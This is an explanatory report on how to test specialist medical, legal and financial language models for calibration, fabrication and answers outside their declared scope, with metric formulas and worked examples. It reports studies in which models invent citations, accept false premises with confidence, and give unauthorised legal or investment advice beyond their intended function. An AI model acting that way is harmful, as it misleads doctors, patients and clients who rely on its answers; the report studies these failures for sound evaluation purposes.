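# Calibration and Fabrication in Medical, Legal and Financial AI Models on Questions Outside Their Specialty

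## Calibration, fabrication and the limits of a specialist model's domain

Hospitals, law firms and banks now use language models, the programs behind chatbots, that have been adapted to their own fields. A cardiology model answers questions about heart disease and the drugs for it, while others draft contracts or read company accounts. How far a professional can rely on such a model depends on its accuracy, its calibration and how often it fabricates. A model is well calibrated if the confidence it gives with an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. It fabricates when it invents content, such as a citation, figure or finding with no source behind it.

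Suppose a doctor asks a hospital's cardiology assistant about a patient who takes lisinopril and has just found out that she is pregnant. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, a widely used type of blood pressure drug. Its US label, which DrugCentral reproduces, carries a boxed warning to stop the drug as soon as possible once pregnancy is detected, because drugs of this kind can injure or kill the developing fetus. Any medical model will probably give that warning. The doctor's harder questions are which drug should replace it and how much the weeks of exposure so far matter. These belong to perinatal medication consultation, which *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Real-World Perinatal Medication Consultations* describes as a core clinical pharmacy service with its own way of weighing benefit and risk for mother and fetus. The assistant may answer in the same confident tone it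 uses for heart failure doses, and add a reference that does not exist. Did specializing the model in cardiology cause this, or would the general model it was built on have done the same?

### Three ways to specialise a model

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on material from the field, adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what text it produces. Retrieval and system prompts leave the weights unchanged. In retrieval, software searches a document collection for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. The simplest method is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the developer puts before every question, for instance to answer as a cardiologist and cite guidelines. Removing the documents or the instruction leaves the original model, whereas a fine-tuned model uses its new weights for every question, including those unrelated to the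 field.

A specialist model is a language model that a developer has trained further on material from one profession. A specialist product is a tool sold to one profession, usually a language model connected to a curated document collection. The language model in it may or may not be a specialist model. The base model is the general model the developer started from, and it is the fairest comparison for a specialist model because ideally the two differ only in the added training.

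*ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) compares fine-tuning with retrieval, using the same literature on electrocardiography (the reading of the heart's electrical traces) for both. On 534 multiple-choice questions checked by an expert, the small version of the general model Llama 3.1 scored 73.0%. Fine-tuning altered the model and raised its score to 84.3%, while retrieval raised it by almost the same amount, to 85.0%, without altering the model.

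### In-domain, adjacent and remote questions

In-domain questions fall within the declared scope of the model or product. Adjacent questions fall just outside it, but users will plausibly ask them anyway. Remote questions are unrelated to it. For the cardiology assistant, the usual dose of lisinopril in heart failure is in-domain, lisinopril in pregnancy is adjacent, and the notice period in a tenancy agreement is remote. The boundary depends on what the developer declares, so if a vendor advertises a tool for "medicine", the pregnancy question is in-domain.

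Even within medicine, a model's accuracy can depend a good deal on the specialty. *Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven clinical specialties. OpenBioLLM-70B, a biomedical model built on Llama 3, answered 88.0% of the biomedical engineering questions correctly, compared with 86.8% for the general Llama-3.1-70B. In infectious diseases, it scored 72.3%, compared with 75.0% for the general model. Llama 3.1 is a later release than Llama 3, so this is not a clean comparison with the base model.

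A legal model's domain is limited by jurisdiction as well as by topic. An assistant trained on New York contracts may get a question about a German lease, where the topic is familiar but the governing rule is different.

A specialist model's domain is also limited by the date its document collection closed. In *News 03/13/1992* (1992), the US Food and Drug Administration announced that ACE inhibitors would have to carry a boxed pregnancy warning, after reports of more than 50 cases of fetal harm over several years. Labels had already mentioned the risk less prominently, so a collection that closed a month earlier would have contained a true but weaker warning. Models do not always do worse on newer questions, however. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave four open models eight years of Spain's examination for specialist medical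 training. Each model scored 1.2 to 4.9 points higher on the latest exam, which candidates sat after all four models were released, than on the older ones, though the latest exam may have been easier.

A specialist model can face a new kind of task within its own subject. In a study by Ahrens and colleagues, a cardiologist wrote 40 more complex questions for the electrocardiography models, many of them about relationships between findings. The fine-tuned versions did slightly worse on these than their base models, and each gave more completely incorrect answers. Forty questions and one grader are thin evidence, but the result is a reason not to treat the multiple-choice gains as competence in the whole subject.

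A tool built for consultants may also receive questions from nurses or patients, who may phrase them differently or use another language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared seven languages and found that models had significantly lower calibration error in English than in every other language except French. *Calibrated?* (2026) examines a subtler change by adding a patient's sexual orientation or religion to a medical question and measuring the effect on accuracy and confidence.

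### Measuring calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if, among the answers it gives with confidence *p*, a fraction *p* are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is a property of a set of answers and is separate from accuracy. Measuring it requires a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer.

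Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin *m*, *N* is the total number of answers, acc is the share of answers in the bin that are right, and conf is their mean confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with a confidence of 0.9 and 40 with a confidence of 0.6. If 45 of the 60 and 24 of the 40 are right, the accuracies are 0.75 and 0.6, and the ECE is 0.6 × |0.75 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.6 − 0.6| = 0.09.

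The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A confidence of 0.9 costs 0.01 on a right answer and 0.81 on a wrong one. Lower is better, as with ECE.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (many papers write AUROC). It is the probability that a right answer, drawn at random, has higher confidence than a wrong one:

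$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{C}{P}$$

*P* is the number of pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and *C* is the number of those pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with a tie usually counting as half. If two right answers have confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

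None of these metrics is enough on its own. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of zero, but its AUC is 0.5 and its confidence doesn't help a doctor decide which answers to check. Its Brier score of 0.21 partly reflects this problem because the score combines calibration with discrimination. AUC doesn't measure calibration, so subtracting 0.2 from every confidence leaves it unchanged. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and because it adds up absolute gaps, it can't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

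Published figures need some care because authors use the same terms differently. She, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, call a high AUC good "calibration", though AUC measures discrimination. Testoni and Calixto report the average of ECE and Brier score as one calibration figure. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compute the Brier score over all the answer options, so it can reach 2, while the formula above has a maximum of 1.

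### Where the confidence comes from

All these formulas require a confidence value, and there are several ways to get one. The most direct is to use token probabilities. A token is a word or piece of a word, and the model computes a probability for each one it might produce next. On a multiple-choice question, the tester reads the probabilities of the option labels and rescales them to add up to one. For a free-text answer, the tester averages over the answer's tokens, so the result partly measures how natural the phrasing is. Raw values tend to be close to 1. On the Spanish examination, for example, the general model Gemma-3-27B had a mean confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.76.

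A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works even with products that hide their token probabilities, but small models in particular tend to give nearly the same number every time. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

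The third source is agreement between repeated samples. The tester asks the model the same question ten times with some randomness on, and if six answers match, the confidence is 0.6. Testoni and Calixto got their best overall results from a measure of this kind, which took ten runs per question. It fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. On a sample of 200 specialist-level medical questions, She and colleagues found that agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.522.

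Most users see none of these numbers, only wording such as "this is clearly" or "it may be", or no hedge at all. To put numbers on this wording, Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers of each language to mark the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read the most doubtful phrasings as more confident than the others did, and Japanese speakers read the firmest ones as less confident. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the lowest calibration error, followed by repeated samples, wording and stated percentages. In a smaller check on free-text answers, wording did better than token probabilities (ECE of 0.490 against 0.537), but both were poorly calibrated.

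The same source of confidence can also give different numbers for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring token probability. The mean probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, and the mean AUC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, the change reversed whether token probability or stated percentage looked better calibrated. Retrieval and system prompts add text before the answer, so they can shift measured confidence without changing the model's weights. A calibration figure is therefore nearly impossible to interpret unless its source and prompt are reported with it.

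### Accuracy, calibration and fabrication can move separately

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that MedGemma-27B, a medical model that Google made from Gemma-3-27B, was 2.3 points less accurate than its base model on the Spanish questions but better calibrated, with an ECE lower by 0.026. Both models were overconfident, and the medical training lowered mean confidence by 0.047, about twice as much as it lowered accuracy, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed. AUC rose by only 0.002, which means the medical model was less confident overall but its confidence was no better at distinguishing correct answers from errors.

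Calibration can change without a change in accuracy. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to report its confidence more accurately. On school mathematics problems its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04, while accuracy across the three subjects in the training hardly changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that the training had not covered, AUC improved from 0.67 to 0.73 but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. Whether the training improved the model's confidence reports on TruthfulQA therefore depends on which of the two measures matters to a hospital.

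Fabrication doesn't closely track either of them. A right answer can come with an invented citation, and a wrong one can come from a real guideline that the model has garbled. The relationship is weaker still when models can abstain, meaning that they decline to answer or reply that the answer is not known. Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If one abstains on 20 of the rest and invents something for 10, while the other invents something for all 30, the second fabricates three times as often with the same accuracy.

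Some evidence suggests that a model's confidence does not show when a correct answer rests on unsound reasoning. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues asked the models to justify each option on a subset of the Spanish questions with physicians' commentary. Between 13% and 38% of correct answers, depending on the model, dismissed at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason, which a test that scores only the final answer would miss. Confidence in those answers was no lower than in the soundly argued ones. Another language model graded the justifications and made some errors that inflate these percentages, and not every unsound reason is fabricated.

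### Worse everywhere is not worse at the edge

A specialist model can do badly on adjacent questions because further training has made it weaker overall, not because it has lost ability on those questions in particular. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test on medical cases, specialised medical models scored lowest as a group, behind general open models, across the test's themes. MedGemma-27B was less accurate than its base model in 13 of the 18 specialties with enough questions to compare. Specialist models can also be overconfident within their own field. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama 3.1, was more overconfident than the general model on medical terminology.

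It is also not enough to show that a specialist model's confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar questions, because the same happens to general models and so may not be due to specialisation. In the main experiment by She and colleagues, the general model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fell from 72.2% accuracy on US licensing questions to 14.8% on specialist-level ones, and its AUC fell from 0.781 to 0.506, roughly chance. The second set of questions was harder but still medical.

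The claim that specialisation does particular damage on adjacent questions needs four measurements, from the specialist and its base model on both in-domain and adjacent questions. Suppose the specialist's expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 in-domain and 0.35 on adjacent questions, and the base model's is 0.15 and 0.25. The specialist is worse by 0.10 in both places, so the difference in differences, its disadvantage on adjacent questions minus its disadvantage in-domain, is zero. If the specialist's ECE on adjacent questions were 0.42 instead, the difference in differences would be 0.07, which a tester could begin to attribute to leaving the domain.

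## Testing a specialist model on the questions its users ask

To get those four measurements, a tester needs a set of in-domain questions, a set of adjacent ones, and both models' answers to all of them. A tester who redraws the scope, drops awkward questions or picks a confidence cutoff after seeing the answers can unintentionally favour one model, so these decisions belong in a dated plan written before either model runs.

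### Writing down the scope

The plan starts with the developer's statement of what the system is for. Clinicians at Duke University's hospitals use Scout, which answers questions about one patient's record and links each claim to its source. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Scout does not diagnose or recommend treatment. Asking when a patient last had a potassium test is therefore in-domain for Scout, and asking whether to stop the same patient's lisinopril is adjacent.

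American law already has a boundary of this kind. People without a law licence may give general legal information, but only licensed attorneys may apply the law to someone's particular situation. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) turns that rule into a test. It uses 65 court rulings on unlicensed legal help, from 33 courts, and makes each case into a scenario with three prompts and a rubric that follows the court's reasoning. Labels based on court decisions are easier to defend than labels based on a boundary the tester invents, though the exact rule differs from state to state.

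In finance, a conversation as a whole may amount to investment advice even when no single reply does. Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Between the Lines* that investment advice in the US typically involves a personalised recommendation to buy, sell or hold particular securities. A customer can start by asking what an exchange-traded fund is and end up with a personal strategy.

A specialist model's written scope should list tasks as well as topics, because some tasks within a topic may be in scope while others are not. It should also name the intended users, the jurisdiction and the date on which the document collection closed.

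### Sampling questions from the logs

Questions that testers make up are likely to be tidier than real ones, so logs of actual use are the better source. Medicine has the most evidence on what professionals ask. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) invited clinicians to type in their own questions and choose between two models' answers. Across 1,571 comparisons by 357 clinicians, about a third of the questions were requests for medical facts or evidence, another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and a fifth described cases for diagnosis. A language model sorted the questions, and clinicians may ask different things at work than on a site for comparing models. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (2026), users of a clinical assistant kept diaries. Of the 90 entries, 47 involved treatment advice and 31 involved individual study, mostly by students and residents.

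The Duke logs are much larger, with 80,465 tasks from 2,635 users. Users asked for a summary in about 40% of the tasks and asked Scout to evaluate or derive something in 14.7%. This second group is a natural place to look for requests that cross into diagnosis. It made up 43.4% of the tasks from registered nurses, although the 148 nurses had joined through early trials and may not be typical. A sample drawn without regard to the user's role could easily miss such a difference.

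The tester also has to choose whether to sample tasks or users. The most active fifth of Scout's users produced 59% of the tasks, and 45.6% of tasks used a saved or repeated prompt. A random sample of tasks therefore mostly reflects heavy users, which is right for estimating how many errors the hospital will see in a month. To learn whether a typical user is safe, the tester should sample users first and then a few questions from each.

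Follow-up turns need special care because users often leave the model's specialty in them. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) found 972 conversations in public chatbot logs in which someone wanted practical legal guidance. In 31.4% of them the request came after the first message, and 25.3% covered more than one legal topic. The users were members of the public on a general chatbot, and the sample was enriched with legal conversations, so these figures are not rates for lawyers. About 20% of the conversations in the study by Wu and colleagues had more than one turn, as did 18.5% of the patient conversations in *Directional AI Advice* (2026). Scout treated every task separately during the study, so its logs contain no follow-ups.

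Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues (2026), in *From Information to Delegation*, found that long ChatGPT and Gemini sessions often moved between unrelated topics, and split the sessions into single-topic pieces before analysing them. A test of adjacent questions should keep each session whole, because the changes of topic are part of what needs testing. But if each model answers the earlier turns itself, the two conversations will differ by the third question. Replaying the logged conversation up to the question being tested gives both models the same input, though neither wrote the earlier answers in it.

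There is much less evidence of what lawyers and financial professionals ask. Bilal and colleagues had 1.53 million prompts, but they came from consumers. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined citations of the data provider FactSet, without access to what analysts typed. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) used a language model to write "realistic" legal queries from a court document and an invented persona, which gives variety but no evidence of what lawyers ask. Researchers also change real queries before using them in tests. The question bank in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) consists of physicians' questions that the researchers deidentified, rewrote and filtered, and rewriting can remove the ambiguity that made a question hard.

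A new product has no logs of user questions. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, suggests a shadow deployment, in which the model runs beside the existing workflow and staff record its answers without acting on them. This collects real questions before anyone relies on the answers.

### Grading distance and marking the answers

At least two people who know the profession should label each question as in-domain, adjacent or remote. They should each work alone, using the written scope, without seeing any model's answer. A finer scale could show whether calibration worsens gradually with distance from the specialty, but the labelers would probably agree less often.

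Raw agreement between graders can be misleading. Mohseni and Spanakis had two reviewers check a model's labels on 200 conversations. The reviewers agreed 96.5% of the time on whether the user wanted guidance, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.927. They agreed 94.9% of the time on whether the topic label was right, but kappa was only 0.561 because they accepted nearly every label, which would produce high agreement by chance alone. The reviewers also started from the model's labels, which may have biased them toward accepting those labels. When graders still disagree about a question after discussion, the tester should keep it in a separate group, because dropping such questions would remove the cases nearest the boundary.

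Next, an expert records whether each question has an answer and, if it does, the answer, a source that supports it, and the date on which the source did so. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) links every medical claim in its scoring criteria to a passage in a particular version of a source, so the affected items can be found when a guideline changes.

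Cardiologists who can mark answers to the in-domain questions may be the wrong people to mark answers about pregnancy. Even competent outsiders can miss errors. At Duke, clinicians testing discharge summaries found that Scout sometimes added up doses wrongly, and only reviewers who knew the conventions of clinical notes could see the mistake.

Some questions can't be answered until the user supplies another fact, and the right response is to ask for it. The attorneys who reviewed transcripts for Escher and colleagues named the failure to gather essential facts as a central problem. In *LiveMedBench*, even the top models often failed to seek missing information before giving advice. If the tester grades responses to such questions only as right or wrong, a model that assumes the most common circumstances can be marked correct for a lucky guess.

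### Adding false premises and unanswerable questions

Logs probably contain too few questions with false assumptions to measure how a model handles them, so the tester has to write some. For example, "What reduced dose of lisinopril does the US label recommend in pregnancy?" has a false premise, because the label says to stop the drug. A model passes if it corrects the premise and fails if it supplies a dose. An unanswerable question might ask about the results of an invented trial or a court ruling issued after the document collection closed. Mohseni and Spanakis cite earlier research in which publicly available language models often invented material and confidently accepted false premises when asked about law.

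Each false-premise question needs a matching question whose premise is true, such as one asking what the label says to do when pregnancy is detected. Otherwise a model that objects to everything gets a perfect score. The false premises should be equally plausible in the in-domain and adjacent sets, or a difference in scores may only reflect more convincing false premises in one set. Someone also has to search for each invented case or trial, since a made-up name can turn out to be real. The results belong in a separate table from the log questions, because combining them would make accuracy and calibration depend on how many false-premise questions the tester chose to include.

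### Running the specialist and its base model

Testing the base model as well is necessary because general models are also better calibrated on some subjects than on others. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on 100 examination questions from each of 20 medical specialties. Mean expected calibration error ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine.

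*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the biomedical model OpenBioLLM and for Llama-3-70B, the general model of the same family. OpenBioLLM answered 59.2% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 77.9%, and Llama-3-70B answered 63.4% correctly with a mean confidence of 57.3%. OpenBioLLM was about as confident when wrong (78.1%) as when right (77.7%), while Llama-3-70B's confidence was 5.9 points higher when it was right. All the questions came from medical licensing examinations, so the results compare the models only within the biomedical model's specialty.

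Both models should get the same prompts, documents and sampling settings. Boie and colleagues first asked the model for an answer, then showed it that answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Replies in an unusable format should count as failures, because if they were dropped, the two models would be scored on different questions.

Specialist products make this step harder. Zhao and colleagues reached OpenEvidence, a clinical search product, through its website but ran the other models under fixed prompts. Partly for this reason, they drew no conclusion about medical systems as a class. If the vendor names the language model inside its product, the tester can run that model without the document collection. The difference between the product's results and the model's then measures the whole product, including its search and instructions.

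### Scoring the answers: a worked example

As an invented example, suppose a specialist model and its base model answer the same 200 questions adjacent to the specialty, and each gets 142 right. Each answer comes with a stated confidence of 0.60, 0.80 or 0.95.

| Confidence | Specialist: right of total | Gap | Base model: right of total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 24 of 40 | 0.00 | 48 of 80 | 0.00 |
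| 0.80 | 42 of 60 | 0.10 | 60 of 80 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 76 of 100 | 0.19 | 34 of 40 | 0.10 |

Weighting each gap by the share of answers in its bin gives the two calibration errors:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{specialist}}=\tfrac{40}{200}(0)+\tfrac{60}{200}(0.10)+\tfrac{100}{200}(0.19)=0.125$$

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{base}}=\tfrac{80}{200}(0)+\tfrac{80}{200}(0.05)+\tfrac{40}{200}(0.10)=0.04$$

Both models are 71% accurate, so accuracy alone does not distinguish them. AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.575 for the specialist and 0.626 for the base model. Neither model is good at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the specialist is slightly worse.

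The specialist makes 24 errors at a confidence of 0.95, and the base model makes 6. If a hospital checks every answer below 0.95, four times as many errors reach doctors unchecked with the specialist, but staff check only 100 of its answers, compared with 160 of the base model's. If staff can check only 100 answers from whichever model they use, the base model's 40 most confident answers and 60 of its 80 answers at 0.80 would go unchecked. About 21 of those would be wrong, compared with 24 for the specialist. The specialist makes more confident errors mostly because it gives more answers a confidence of 0.95, and only slightly because it ranks its answers less well.

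Now suppose that the specialist's in-domain ECE is 0.05 and the base model's is 0.04. The difference in differences is

$$(0.125-0.04)-(0.05-0.04)=0.085-0.01=0.075$$

The specialist's calibration disadvantage is 0.075 larger on adjacent questions than in its own field. All four ECE figures should appear beside this difference in differences, because it can be positive even when the specialist is no worse calibrated than the base model on adjacent questions. If both models state 0.95 confidence for every answer and are right on 71% of adjacent questions, each has an adjacent ECE of 0.24. If the specialist is right on 93% of in-domain questions and the base model on 90%, their in-domain ECEs are 0.02 and 0.05. The difference in differences is then 0.03, entirely because the specialist is better calibrated in its own field.

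The tester needs to count fabrications separately, by listing every citation, figure and quotation in an answer, looking each one up, and recording whether it exists and whether it supports the claim. Counting per answer shows how often users encounter a fabrication, while counting per citation avoids penalising a model for citing more. Finding no fabrications in a small sample doesn't show that the true rate is zero. Yeh and colleagues report that reviewers in an earlier trial of Scout found no fabricated content in 187 claims, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

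Abstention complicates every other score, because a model that declines the hardest questions will look more accurate and perhaps better calibrated on the rest. One solution is to run the test twice, first letting the models decline and then requiring an answer. The first run gives the abstention rate, and the second gives every model's calibration on the same questions. Boie and colleagues point out that abstaining based on confidence also withholds correct answers. If the specialist in the example declined whenever its confidence was below 0.95, it would avoid 34 errors but lose 66 correct answers.

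### Bins, sample size and intervals

The same answers can give different ECEs depending on the number of bins. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at a confidence of 0.82, of which 46 are right, and 50 at 0.88, of which 39 are right. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two groups fall into different bins, and ECE is 0.10. In the worked example, all the non-zero gaps have the same sign, so merging bins would not change the ECE.

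The number of bins used to compute expected calibration error (ECE) varies. *Beyond ECE* (2026) describes 15 as usual, while *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) uses 10. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), moving from 10 bins to 20 changed one model's ECE by up to about 13% of its value, because its stated confidence clustered on a few numbers such as 95 and 100. Some methods choose the number of bins from the data. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) tries the cube root of the number of examples, rounded down, which gives five bins for 200 questions. ECESweep, the method in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. The tester should choose one binning rule in the test plan and report results under a second as a check.

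Small samples also inflate ECE, because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as error in either direction. By a rough calculation, a perfectly calibrated model with the base model's bin sizes would still show an average ECE of about 0.037, so the base model's 0.04 is not evidence of miscalibration. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) drew repeated samples of 50 to 500 items from one dataset and found that ECE varied much more in smaller samples. A low ECE can also mislead. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that is always highly confident can look well calibrated where accuracy is high. An easy in-domain set could hide this problem until the questions become harder.

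A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the result. The tester draws 200 adjacent questions at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping both models' answers to each question together, then does the same with the in-domain set and recomputes the difference in differences. The tester repeats this process, say, 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If the set contains several turns from one conversation, the tester should draw whole conversations. The tester should also draw all versions of a reworded question together, because they carry less information than the same number of separate questions. Omar and colleagues, for example, turned 655 questions into 1,965 by rephrasing each one twice.

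Pairing narrows the confidence interval because a hard question is usually hard for both models. In the worked example, the adjacent difference is 0.085. If the two models' errors were unrelated, its 95% interval would run from about −0.003 to 0.173. With a correlation of 0.6 between the models' gaps, the interval narrows to about 0.029 to 0.141. The difference in differences, 0.075, also includes noise from the in-domain set. If that set is as large and noisy as the adjacent set, the interval runs from about −0.004 to 0.154, so 200 questions of each kind would not quite be enough to rule out zero, but 400 of each probably would be.

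Hospitals often test on far fewer cases. At Duke, a reusable Scout task can go to a trial group of up to about five users after scoring above 85% on at least five patient cases. With exactly five cases, it must succeed on all of them. A task that works only 55% of the time would pass a five-case test about once in twenty attempts. Release to larger groups requires at least 30 evaluated runs, and Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that no one has independently validated the thresholds.

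### Benchmarks the models may have seen

A public benchmark saves the tester from collecting questions, but those questions may be in the model's training data. Of the 38 models in *LiveMedBench*, 32 scored lower on cases published after their training data ended than on the full set. Most of the drops were modest, and the largest was about four percentage points. They may reflect both memorisation of older cases and a lack of newer medical knowledge. Giving six models access to medical sources raised all their scores on cases from January 2026, so missing knowledge explains some of the drop.

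A specialist's extra training material may include old examination questions that the base model never saw, or saw less often. This would raise the specialist's accuracy within its domain but not on adjacent questions, and the gap would look just like a drop in accuracy caused by leaving the domain. Private questions from recent logs are the best protection against this. Rewording a public question helps less, because its facts may still match the version in the training material.

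### Multiple-choice questions and AI judges

Multiple-choice questions have advantages for measuring calibration. Each answer is either right or wrong, so no judge is needed, and token probabilities are easy to use. The two models also choose from the same options, so differences in style do not matter.

Few users ask multiple-choice questions, and a model that only picks a letter cannot invent a reference. The format can also become too easy. Zhao and colleagues tested ten models on 319 multiple-choice questions about clinical guidelines, and every model answered between 311 and 318 correctly, so the scores barely distinguished them. On open-ended scenarios built from real laboratory reports, the same models earned 18% to 45% of the available points, though the scoring rules also differed, so the gap doesn't reflect difficulty alone. A sensible test uses multiple choice for the main calibration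 comparison and free text for fabrication, abstention and advice.

Free-text answers need a grader. HealthBench, a 2025 set of open-ended health conversations, scores each answer against a rubric that physicians wrote for that conversation. Writing these rubrics is expensive, so *LiveMedBench* uses language models to turn physicians' published advice into similar ones. Each criterion carries a weight from −10 to 10. An answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive weights and limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for saying to stop lisinopril, 6 for arranging specialist advice on a replacement, and −8 for an invented reference. An answer that does all three scores (10 + 6 − 8)/16, or 0.5. An answer that only says to stop the drug, and invents nothing, scores 10/16, or 0.63. The score combines fabrication and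 completeness, which is another reason to count inventions separately.

AI judges are more reliable with a rubric than without one. *LiveMedBench* compared AI judges' scores with those of two physicians on 50 cases. The correlation was 0.26 for a judge that gave an overall impression and 0.54 for one that worked through the criteria. The judge that gave an overall impression tended to reward length and miss safety hazards. Zhao and colleagues found much closer agreement. On 1,296 separate criteria, their grader matched the majority of three physicians with an F1 score of 0.930, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual physicians averaged 0.904 in a similar comparison. However, all the answers came from one model, and agreement was lowest on whether an answer had applied the evidence correctly, which was also where the physicians disagreed most.

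Even a good rubric can favour longer answers. When Zhao and colleagues told two models to give more detail, the answers were three or four times as long as the concise versions and scored higher. A specialist that writes more briefly than its base model may therefore lose points for brevity alone. The tester should report answer lengths, hide from the judge which model wrote each answer, and have people check a sample from both models. The tester should also search a database to confirm that each citation exists, since a judge may mistake a plausible invented title for a real one.

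### Testing for out-of-scope advice

For some adjacent questions, the developer wants the model to give no answer. Zhou treats advice beyond the declared function of regulated software as a failure even if it is technically correct, because it can breach regulations or an institution's policy. In Zhou's example, an assistant is supposed to explain how to configure a clinical research platform, but a user asks it which treatment to choose. Zhou proposes testing the boundary of the declared function with a list of prompts, each paired with an expected response, which may be a refusal, a redirection, or an alternative that policy allows. The developer reruns a fixed set of these test prompts whenever the model, its prompts, retrieval settings or documents change, and adds new test prompts over time because a fixed list becomes outdated.

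Zhou suggests checking automatically for typical refusal phrases and forbidden keywords. This is simple to do but can easily misclassify replies. Escher and colleagues reproduce a 2023 reply from GPT-3.5 to someone who had shouted a resignation at a manager. A phrase check could count it as a refusal because it begins "I am not a lawyer, but I can offer some general information", though it then discusses what resigning usually implies. Over-refusal also needs a test, using in-domain questions that contain the same alarming words.

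Escher and colleagues used a language model to classify 26,910 responses from 23 general chatbots, and it classified 58.4% as containing unauthorised legal practice. The prompts were designed to draw out such advice, so this figure does not measure how often it happens in everyday use. Newer models gave such advice more often and referred people to lawyers less often. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave far less legal advice than Claude Fable 5, which the researchers link to Anthropic having dropped its earlier instruction to avoid the impression of giving specific legal advice. A specialist built on a newer general model could therefore be more likely to answer outside its scope for reasons unrelated to its specialist training.

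In finance, Li and colleagues tested whether a language model could detect investment advice that emerges only over several turns. Without examples, it caught 54% of cases in short conversations and 42% in long ones; with examples, it caught 83% and 84%. Language models wrote the conversations and supplied the reference labels, so the figures partly measure how far one model agrees with another. They also don't account for false alarms, so a detector that flagged every conversation would score 100%.

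### What current evaluations leave out

Medicine has the broadest set of evaluations, but they cover different parts of the procedure. Boie and colleagues measure calibration by specialty, but only in general models. *LiveMedBench* includes specialist models and uses real cases, but its rubric scores contain no confidence values, so ECE can't be computed from them. Whether general or specialised models perform better may also depend on the choice of questions. Zhao and colleagues note that one study found general models ahead of specialised clinical tools on medical benchmarks, while another found a specialised tool ahead on doctors' real queries.

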